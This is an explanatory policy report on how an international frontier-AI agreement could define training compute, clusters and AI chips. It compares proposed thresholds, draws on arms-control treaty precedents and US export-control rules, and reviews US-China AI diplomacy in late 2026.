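# Defining compute, training runs and accelerators in international agreements on frontier AI

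## What the definitions have to do, and where matters stand

In an international agreement on frontier AI, states would promise one another to restrict how they and the companies on their territory develop the most capable AI models. No such treaty exists. Researchers and campaigners have published several proposals for one, and most would restrict computing by limiting how many specialised chips may be housed together without supervision, or how much arithmetic may go into a single model. The effect of these limits depends on their wording, so a treaty must define which chips count, how many of them make a cluster, and where one training run ends and the next begins.

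One complete draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit large training runs and inspect large collections of chips. Article II contains the definitions, which the later prohibitions depend on.

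### Chips, clusters and training runs

A current AI model consists of parameters, billions or trillions of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. A training run is a computation that sets those numbers or changes them later. Post-training is further training after a model's first large run, for example to make it better at reasoning.

Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition of floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as a few significant digits and a scale, similar to scientific notation (6.02 × 10^23). Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation. FLOP is the total number of these operations and measures the size of a training run. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second and measures the speed of a machine. The abbreviations look similar, but confusing them in a treaty would change what it covers.

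An accelerator is a chip built to do this arithmetic fast. Draft agreements often call it an "AI chip". NVIDIA's H100, which reached the market in 2022, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. It is the usual standard of comparison, and the speed of other hardware is expressed in H100-equivalents. A cluster is a set of accelerators on a network fast enough for them to share one computation.

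Size and speed connect through a simple product:

training FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in actual use × seconds of running time

The lowest threshold at which any of the proposals below would ban a first training run is 10^24 FLOP. A thousand H100s working at half their top speed would reach that total in 23 days. Eight billion people each doing one calculation per second would need about four million years.

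### Why an agreement would limit computing

Governments worry about what a model can do, which nobody can test until the model exists, but its training compute can be known earlier. A developer planning a training run knows how many chips it will use and for how long, and an inspector with access to the building can check both figures during the run. Training compute is an imperfect proxy for danger, because better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of computation, but it gives regulators something to act on in advance.

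The chips are also hard to make and easy to trace to their makers. Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical because accelerators are expensive and specialised and frontier development takes thousands of them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of eight proposals from the Existential Risk Observatory, go through the bottlenecks in the supply chain:

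- ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.
- The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins processor and memory.
- Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need.

With so few factories, an inspectorate could follow each new chip from fabrication to its place in a data centre. Chips that buyers already own are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the total. The claim that compute is countable is therefore much stronger for next year's production than for the existing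 stock.

### What a definition decides

The definitions in an agreement can change what it prohibits even if the wording of the prohibition stays the same. For example, an agreement might say that no party shall carry out a training run above the threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP in the definitions article would prohibit any further training runs of that size, while a threshold of 10^25 would allow them.

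This also happens in the definitions, though less visibly than in the number. If the article defines a training run as one uninterrupted computation, a developer could reach 4 × 10^24 FLOP in five runs of 8 × 10^23, each below the limit. If the definition of an accelerator leaves out the graphics chips in gaming computers, a warehouse full of those chips would count as containing no accelerators, however fast it computed. Koopmanschap and Barten make such a choice openly when they restrict their analysis to AI accelerators, exclude consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors, and leave for later research whether the excluded chips could also be used to break an agreement.

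A working definition of this kind has five parts, and a drafter can get any of them wrong on its own:

- The thing, which may be an object (a chip, a cluster) or an activity (a training run). The MIRI draft needs all three.
- The measure. For a training run this is usually total FLOP. For a cluster it may be FLOP/s, a number of H100-equivalents, or the Total Processing Performance that US export controls use, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers.
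- The number, such as 10^24.
- The exceptions. Under the MIRI proposal a concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents is unlawful in an ordinary building and lawful in a monitored facility.
- The body or procedure that may change any of this. Scher and colleagues expect that the parties may want to move their training thresholds during the negotiation or after the agreement takes effect.

The last part is easy to neglect because a treaty looks finished once it is signed. Koopmanschap and Barten identify two trends that weaken any fixed compute limit. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given dangerous capability, so the limit has to fall over time to keep covering that capability. Better chips, and methods of training across slow connections, let the same amount of compute fit into smaller buildings or spread over scattered machines, which makes even an unchanged limit harder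 to enforce.

### The thresholds in published proposals

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four give no threshold. Wasil and colleagues (2024), Harack and colleagues (2025), Baker and colleagues (2025), and Scher and Thiergart (2025) discuss how states could verify an agreement and leave the numbers to its negotiators. The other four are the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre (2025). The table gives their thresholds as Koopmanschap and Barten interpret them. The conversions into H100s are approximate and assume 10^15 FLOP/s per chip.

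| Proposal | Bans training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Bans clusters above | Licenses or monitors clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 FLOP for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | no figure | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
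| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

The strictest and loosest bans on training differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because the proposals have different aims. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress near where it stood in 2025, and they deliberately chose a low threshold because nobody knows at what scale dangerous capabilities appear. In the two proposals that ban training at 10^27 FLOP, licensing starts at 10^25, which is above the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. Miotti and colleagues also require a licence for modifications that make an existing model more capable, and they set no FLOP threshold for this requirement.

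The training limit and the cluster limit in a proposal also have to fit each other, and how well they do varies between proposals. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre both set their ban on training runs at 10^27 FLOP. At full speed, the largest cluster that Aguirre would allow reaches that total in 116 days, whereas the largest that Miotti and colleagues would allow needs a little over three years. Few developers would wait three years for one model, so the lower cap on speed would itself prevent many banned runs. In the MIRI draft, 16 H100s at half speed need about four years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP, so a cluster just under the limit poses little threat to the ban. The same 16 chips pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, so the cluster limit hardly protects that threshold.

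Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually detect a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large, visible cooling plant. A site of 1,000 has chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and a site of 100 fits into a 12-metre container. They caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open study, and that a state deliberately hiding its sites might conceal a larger one. Of the five cluster thresholds in the table, the three that trigger licensing or monitoring are set at 1,000 H100s or fewer, too small for satellites to detect reliably. A treaty that uses these three thresholds has to rely on tracking chips from the factory, on declarations and on informants.

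Existing treaty law contains no compute figure that an agreement on frontier AI could adopt. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024 and which the Council presents as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, uses no measure of computing. Its Article 2 follows a definition by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and describes an AI system by function, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That wording covers a spam filter as well as a frontier model. It suits a convention about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, because a small system that decides on welfare claims may do serious harm. However, inspectors could not use it to determine which data centres to visit.

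### The diplomatic position in early December 2026

None of the thresholds in the table appears in the public accounts of talks between the United States and China, the two states on which the MIRI proposal depends. At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session due in November, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Donald Trump told reporters the same day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

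Even this modest arrangement raised questions of definition. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but continued to use its own. The two sides also have no shared definition of an incident. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian opinion article, contrasts this with the nuclear hotline of 1963, whose users understood what a nuclear incident looked like. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Voice of America (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

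On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected three things from the dialogue: exchanging good practice in testing models before release, keeping human judgment in command, and alerting each other to serious incidents (Business Standard, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

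Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The evidence for this agreement is thin. No written statement released after the talks included it, VOA reported. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned preventing AI risks and keeping the technology under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding concerns the use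 of AI in war, and the published accounts of the Shenzhen talks describe no limit on training runs, clusters or chips.

The United States restricts China's access to chips on its own authority and for its own advantage. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced accelerators, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times. The Straits Times also reported, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved when the leaders parted.

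Other governments have asked for more. On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" with the support of 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross "capability thresholds", according to the text quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and specifies no technical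 thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France are not among the signatories. Unlike anything in the table above, a capability threshold would apply to what a finished model can do, so a treaty designed to intervene earlier would still need a measure of the inputs.

The United States explicitly opposes such an institution. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), and he repeated the point at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulatory body at the Security Council on 23 September. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called at the same session for stronger regulatory frameworks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for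 global safety rules* (2026). China's reluctance has to be inferred from its conduct. Beijing advocates human control and international coordination, but it did not sign the September call, and the accounts of its talks with Washington do not show it offering to limit its own training or clusters.

The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) appeared on 3 December, days before a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi within the year. It lists reform of the United Nations, nuclear risk reduction, global energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts, but not AI, as the subjects of a joint statement by three leaders, apparently the American, the Chinese and the Russian.

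## Choosing between a list, a measured limit and a general criterion

Before settling on any number, a drafter has to decide how the agreement will identify the things it covers. Weapons treaties have used three methods, and each would produce a different definition of an AI chip:

- A list names products or types. An AI chip would be any chip in an annex that names the NVIDIA H100, Google's TPU v6e and so on.
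- A measured limit sets a number. An AI chip would be any chip that performs more than a stated number of operations per second.
- A general criterion describes a purpose or a function. An AI chip would be any chip that can usefully train AI models, whatever its maker calls it.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, illustrates the trade-off between certainty and accuracy with an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. "Speed Limit 55" is much easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely", but it is less accurate, because some people drive dangerously at 50 and others safely at 60. The limit is therefore both underinclusive, because it misses some harmful conduct, and overinclusive, because it catches some harmless conduct. Lists and measured limits usually accept some of both errors in return for certainty. A general criterion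 stays closer to the rule's purpose but gives the parties more to argue about.

### Lists

A list gives the parties the most certainty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the version of the MIRI draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) points out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 has a table naming the warships to be scrapped. To check compliance, another navy only had to find out whether a particular ship still existed.

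That worked because the set of old battleships listed in the table could not grow. But chip makers release new models every year or two, and an annex that named the H100 would not cover its successor until the parties added it. The maker and its customers would gain from the delay, as would the government of the country where they operate, which would also have a say in how quickly the annex changed.

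American copyright law shows how quickly a definition tied to one product can fail. In 1992 Congress expected digital audio tape recorders to become common in homes and required their makers to pay royalties. The law applied to devices that could copy "digital musical recordings", which it defined to exclude anything stored on a computer hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court found that the law didn't cover the Rio because it copied from hard drives. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that the statute was obsolete less than six years after Congress passed it.

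A drafter can make a list last longer by naming families instead of individual products. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an annex that lists chemicals in three schedules. Many entries are general formulas. The first entry covers a phosphorus compound with a choice of attached carbon groups, so it includes the nerve agents sarin and soman and many related chemicals that have no common name. OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019), an annotated edition from the organisation that oversees the convention, advises against relying solely on registry numbers to identify a chemical. A variant made with a different isotope may have another number or none, and the organisation's scientific advisers want it to count as the same chemical. A chip's model number is an even weaker identifier because the manufacturer assigns it.

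The annex also contains guidelines for deciding what belongs on each schedule. For the strictest schedule, states consider whether anyone has developed the chemical as a weapon, whether its structure and likely properties are close to those of a listed agent, and whether it has any significant permitted use. A chip annex could include similar guidelines, so a dispute about a new product would at least start from agreed questions.

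### Measured limits

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, prohibits underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). Because the limit is a measured yield, the parties do not have to agree on what a device was for or how it worked. According to the Arms Control Association, they can estimate the yield from seismic signals, measure the shock wave in the ground near the explosion, and send inspectors to the site.

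The limit still needed an allowance for error. Soviet negotiators pointed out that a weapon with a predicted yield of 145 kilotons might turn out more powerful, as the Nuclear Museum explains. The two sides therefore agreed, in a statement of understanding, to tolerate one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* traces this statement to the papers that accompanied the treaty to the US Senate. Despite the understanding, the conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) alleged that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty. The Senate had still not approved the treaty at that point, and it entered into force only in December 1990.

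A compute limit is easier to obey than a yield limit. Operations accumulate over days or weeks, so a developer can stop before reaching 10^24 FLOP, whereas a weapons designer learns the yield only after the explosion. An outside inspector may still be unable to tell whether the developer stayed within the limit. If she knows the number of chips and the running time exactly, but knows only that the developer used between 30% and 50% of the chips' top speed, her estimate might run from 0.8 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which spans the limit. The agreement would have to state which figure counts.

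The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, avoids this problem by setting no numerical limit. Its first article prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026), so a confirmed nuclear explosion of any size is a breach. An agreement on AI could hardly ban all training, because hospitals, banks and universities routinely train small models. It has to set a limit somewhere along a continuous range, and people will work just below it.

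Progress in hardware can also make a limit obsolete. In 1991 the US government defined a supercomputer, for export control, as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers caught up so quickly that the government raised the limit six times by the end of 2000, to 85 billion, more than 400 times the original. By then, buyers could link cheap uncontrolled machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept the measure until 2006. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, American manufacturers lost sales while the countries the controls targeted could assemble the same computing power from parts.

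Chip makers can also design chips to stay within a measured limit. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, NVIDIA modified its A100 and H100 to comply and sold the new versions there as the A800 and H800. The Commerce Department took a year to announce a rule that covered them. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, promised that if companies redesigned a chip around the line again, "I'm going to control it the very next day". A single government can make that threat, but closing such a gap under a treaty would require either the agreement of other parties, perhaps including the one whose company had found it, or a body with power to act for them.

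### General criteria

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon in Article II, not in its schedules of chemicals. The definition covers all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and domestic law enforcement. The types and quantities that a state holds must also fit the purpose it claims.

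Chlorine, for example, is on none of the three schedules, and a waterworks may keep it for disinfection, but it is a chemical weapon when loaded into an artillery shell. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* describes this rule as the general purpose criterion, which covers any chemical intended for use as a weapon, listed or not. A nerve agent invented next year will therefore be covered as soon as it exists, because the definition does not depend on a chemical's composition.

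The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 achieves the same breadth in fewer words. Its parties undertake never to develop, produce or keep germs or toxins in kinds or amounts that have no peaceful justification. The ban applies to these agents "whatever their origin or method of production" (quoted in *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN disarmament office, UNODA). It therefore covers a virus assembled from synthetic DNA, which nobody could make in 1972.

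This breadth makes inspection harder, because an instrument can identify sarin in a sample but can't detect what its owner intends to do with it. The quantity test helps at the extremes, since a laboratory that studies antidotes needs grams of a nerve agent, not tonnes. Between those extremes, an inspector has to judge whether the owner's explanation is believable.

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a general criterion to determine what is prohibited and schedules to identify the chemicals subject to particular verification measures. An unlisted chemical can therefore be an illegal weapon without being subject to those measures. The Biological Weapons Convention has neither schedules nor an inspectorate. This most benefits a state with a secret weapons programme and a plausible civilian explanation for it. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's original parties, ran a very large secret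 programme for years.

A drafter has to define AI chips by what the hardware can do. The chemical definition depends on purpose, so it could not simply be copied. If a chip counted as an AI chip only when its owner intended a prohibited use, every chip in a law-abiding data centre would fall outside the definition, and inspectors would have no reason to count it. Yet an H100 used to answer customers' questions can later be used in an illegal training run. The drafter can address purpose in the articles that set out which uses are lawful.

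#### Design and function

Some general criteria depend on what a thing's maker designed it to do. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and these could blind people by accident, so the negotiators needed wording that distinguished them from weapons designed to blind. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) reports that the negotiators disagreed about what "specifically" meant. The American delegation said the word would cover a laser for which blinding was only one of several functions. The French took it to mean "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". The International Committee of the Red Cross, for which Doswald-Beck worked, objected to resting a prohibition on an ambiguous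 word and asked the delegates to write the American reading into the text, which they did by adding "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

No delegate proposed describing the weapon's technical characteristics, so manufacturers had no power level or wavelength to design around. But this also made the definition depend heavily on a device's stated purpose. In 1995 the Chinese company Norinco was advertising a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. An American rifle-mounted laser could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away, but it was officially described as a device for detecting and jamming optical equipment. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* noted that the agreed wording still permitted lasers directed against optical systems. The Americans cancelled their device in October 1995,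 so the parties never had to decide whether the definition covered it.

Verification also limited the protocol. Ten states wanted to ban production as well as use, but four objected that there was no time to negotiate the verification measures a production ban would require. The final text prohibits only use and transfer.

The MIRI draft combines a design test with a function test. Scher and colleagues define AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations" and add that the term may include other hardware that "can be effectively repurposed". The first phrase leaves room for the argument that the negotiators had in Vienna, since a manufacturer can say that it designed a graphics processor primarily for graphics. The second phrase avoids this problem because it applies regardless of what the designer intended. However, the draft says only that such hardware "may" be included,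 does not specify who decides, and leaves greater precision to an annex.

Function tests tend to cover too much. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, which defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself without a person's active intervention. Commentators soon noticed that this definition included many new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal the law and write a more detailed one. Scher and colleagues concede a similar weakness in their definition of AI, which might be broad enough to include spellcheckers. Such breadth benefits the enforcer, who can choose whom to pursue because everyone is technically in breach. Smaller parties to an agreement led by two powerful states would have good reason to worry about selective enforcement.

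Broad language can also contain a gap. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from placing objects carrying nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down on its target before completing a full circle. American early-warning radar would have missed such an attack. The missile was lawful because, on the accepted reading, an object is not in orbit until it has circled the Earth once. In 1979 the Soviets agreed to a ban that named such missiles.

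### Computing as a proxy for danger

A clearly worded agreement may still cover the wrong things, because compute is only a proxy for dangerous capability. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes rules that fail because the proxy they use no longer matches their purpose. According to the paper, AI is especially prone to this because even a model's developers do not fully understand how it works.

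Better algorithms let developers train dangerous models without exceeding a fixed compute limit. Meanwhile, cheaper computation lets more developers afford to exceed the limit, including many whose models pose no unusual danger. The article illustrates the combined effect with the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, which fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. It concludes that a compute threshold will probably become both overinclusive and underinclusive soon after it takes effect.

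Drafters can adjust the proxy to some extent by setting different thresholds for different kinds of model. President Biden's executive order of 2023, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The lower figure reflected a judgment that a small model of DNA or proteins might be as dangerous as a far larger general one. A separate threshold requires another definition, because someone must decide when training data are "primarily" biological.

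The negotiators of the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons knowingly accepted a poor measure of permanent blindness. Some delegations insisted on defining it with a figure from the Snellen scale, the eye test with rows of letters. According to Doswald-Beck, a specialist told the negotiators that the scale mainly measures blurring, as in cataracts, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. He recommended defining blindness in words, as serious and irreparable loss of sight. The delegates kept the figure because they thought it necessary for establishing violations, but they added a description and recorded that they might revisit the definition.

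An agreement on AI can likewise state the purpose of its numerical limit. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends an explicit purpose clause, frequent review and rapid updating, though it notes that there is little evidence on how well purpose clauses work. Such a clause would help a tribunal interpret an unclear term, but using 9 × 10^23 FLOP would still not violate a limit of 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI draft links its limits to its purpose by presuming that any unauthorised development over the limits is an attempt to create superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to prove the developer's intent. The presumption does not cover dangerous models trained below the limits.

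### Capability and company size as triggers

Given these weaknesses, an agreement could use something other than compute to decide when its duties apply, such as tested capability, as in the "capability thresholds" of the Finnish and Norwegian call. Such a threshold would be tied directly to the danger, and better algorithms would not make it less effective. It would cover a small model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but not a huge one that only forecasts the weather.

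The main objection is that the test comes too late for an agreement meant to prevent such a model, because once the model can be tested, its parameters are already in a file that someone can copy or steal. The results are also easier to dispute than a count of operations, because they depend on which tasks the testers choose, which tools they give the model and how hard they try to bring out its abilities. A developer that wants to stay under the threshold has an incentive to make less effort, and rival governments may refuse to let each other's testers near their best models. Further training can also raise a model's capabilities after it has passed.

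Capability tests work better as a second stage. In the book-website version of the MIRI draft, each state must report training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, including those of companies in its jurisdiction. The proposed international agency may then order a pause if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The agency therefore uses the amount of compute to select which runs to examine, and can stop a run even if it is below the prohibited size. States would need a much fuller definition of "worrisome" before they accepted it.

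Another possible criterion is the developer's size or spending. California's frontier AI law of 2025 reserves some of its duties for developers that exceed both a compute threshold and $500 million in annual revenue. People who favour this approach argue that risk comes from all of an organisation's work, including its research, its security and the models it uses internally, and that a rule about single models misses much of this. A company also cannot avoid the rule by splitting one training run into five. The few firms that spend billions on AI are easy to identify and can afford to comply, while start-ups and universities are exempt.

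These arguments are strong for domestic law but weaker for a treaty. A military laboratory has no revenue, and a state can hide its budget more easily than it can hide a large data centre. Salaries and electricity prices differ between countries, so the same sum buys different amounts of research in Shenzhen and San Francisco. Companies can move spending into subsidiaries or joint ventures. A spending threshold would also start to miss dangerous models sooner than a compute threshold would. Better algorithms let developers train such models while staying under either threshold, but falling hardware prices help them stay under only the spending threshold. In the earlier example, a fixed budget bought 200 times as much image-classifier training after four years.

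Compute remains the most practical first trigger for an agreement that has to act before a model exists and whose parties do not trust one another's accounts. Spending and size could help inspectors decide where to look.

### A combined definition for AI chips

A drafter can use all three methods together, as the European Union's AI Act of 2024 does for models. Its stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which is a general criterion. Most cases can be settled quickly because the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer may argue otherwise, and the European Commission may designate a model below that figure.

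A definition of AI chips on the same pattern could read:

> "AI chip" means any integrated circuit or other computing device, whatever its design, name or method of manufacture, that can perform the calculations used to train or run AI models quickly and cheaply enough to be practical for activities restricted by this Agreement. Graphics processing units, tensor processing units and neural processing units are AI chips if they meet this test. The Parties shall presume that a device with performance above the level in Annex A is an AI chip unless the Party that holds it demonstrates otherwise to the Technical Body. A device below that level is an AI chip if the Technical Body finds that it meets the test in the first sentence.

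The opening words follow the Biological Weapons Convention in making origin irrelevant. The test is what the device can do, regardless of how it is marketed or what its designer says it is for. The phrase about speed and cost is meant to avoid Nevada's mistake, since almost any processor can train a tiny model and the agreement should not cover every laptop. Customs officers can use the named types to know what to expect, and the qualification after them excludes the small neural processing units in phones.

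The presumption puts the burden of proof on the party that has the device and knows most about it. That party might rebut the presumption for a bitcoin-mining chip, which performs one fixed calculation very fast and is useless for training. Below the annex level, the burden moves to the Technical Body, the agreement's expert organ. A manufacturer could still design a chip like the A800 just under that level, but it could no longer be sure that the chip was outside the agreement.

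Companies and states that doubted the Technical Body's independence would dislike that uncertainty. Most of the disputes will be over the word "practical". An agreement could reduce them by giving the Technical Body a deadline for each decision and by applying an adverse finding only to chips sold after it, but every chip sold before the finding would then remain uncounted.

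## Defining the accelerator

A definition that presumes any device above some performance level is an AI chip needs a way to measure performance, and a chip's data sheet lists several measures. Since October 2022, the United States has tried four combinations of these measures in its rules on exporting AI chips to China. After each of the first three, NVIDIA designed a product that fell just outside the rule.

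### What each measure captures

- Speed, in operations per second, determines how long a training run takes. Makers quote a theoretical peak, which real training never reaches.
- Number format is the number of bits each number takes up. Most AI chips do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a speed means little without its format.
- Memory size limits how large a model one chip can hold. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits each, which is too much for an H100 (80 GB) but just fits on NVIDIA's later H200 (141 GB).
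- Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip reads its memory. It often determines how fast a finished model writes, because the chip has to read the parameters again for each new piece of a word.
- Chip-to-chip bandwidth matters when many chips train one model together, since they constantly exchange results.
- Performance density is speed divided by the area of silicon. It identifies small chips that use the same technology as the largest ones, and that a buyer could combine.
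- The manufacturing process, named in nanometres, is something a factory knows about a chip before anyone has tested it. It says little about function, because the same production lines also make phone processors. The names no longer match any physical dimension either. In 2021 Intel renamed its improved 10-nanometre process "Intel 7".

The table compares NVIDIA's H100 with the H20, which the company designed in 2023 for sale in China, and the B300, which belongs to its Blackwell generation. In December 2025, the US government allowed sales of the older H200 to China but kept Blackwell chips out, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The H20 figures come from trade press reports, and the others come from NVIDIA's specifications.

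| | H100 SXM | H20 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 148 | 2,500 |
| Total Processing Performance | 15,824 | 2,368 | 60,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 96 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Performance density (per mm²) | 19.4 | 2.9 | about 35 |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's computing speed. But if each chip holds a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter, the H20 can read the whole model from memory 57 times a second, compared with 48 for the H100, so the H20 can answer a single user faster.

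Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters but consider operations per second more important overall. That is reasonable for a model's first large training run but less clearly right for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model generates huge numbers of attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Much of the work is generating these attempts, which depends on memory bandwidth.

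### Total Processing Performance

US export rules combine speed and number format in one figure, Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the numbers multiplied

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Data sheets count this as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. For the three chips in the table:

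- H100, at 16 bits: 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824
- H20, at 16 bits: 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368
- B300, at 4 bits: 2 × 7,500 × 4 = 60,000

Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so the score stays about the same when the maker quotes a different format. An H100, for example, does twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, but on numbers half as long. The B300 is an exception because NVIDIA gave it extra capacity for 4-bit arithmetic. Its TPP would be lower at 16 bits, at 40,000. The US rules use whichever format gives the highest score. They disregard sparsity, a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero and lets makers advertise double the speed.

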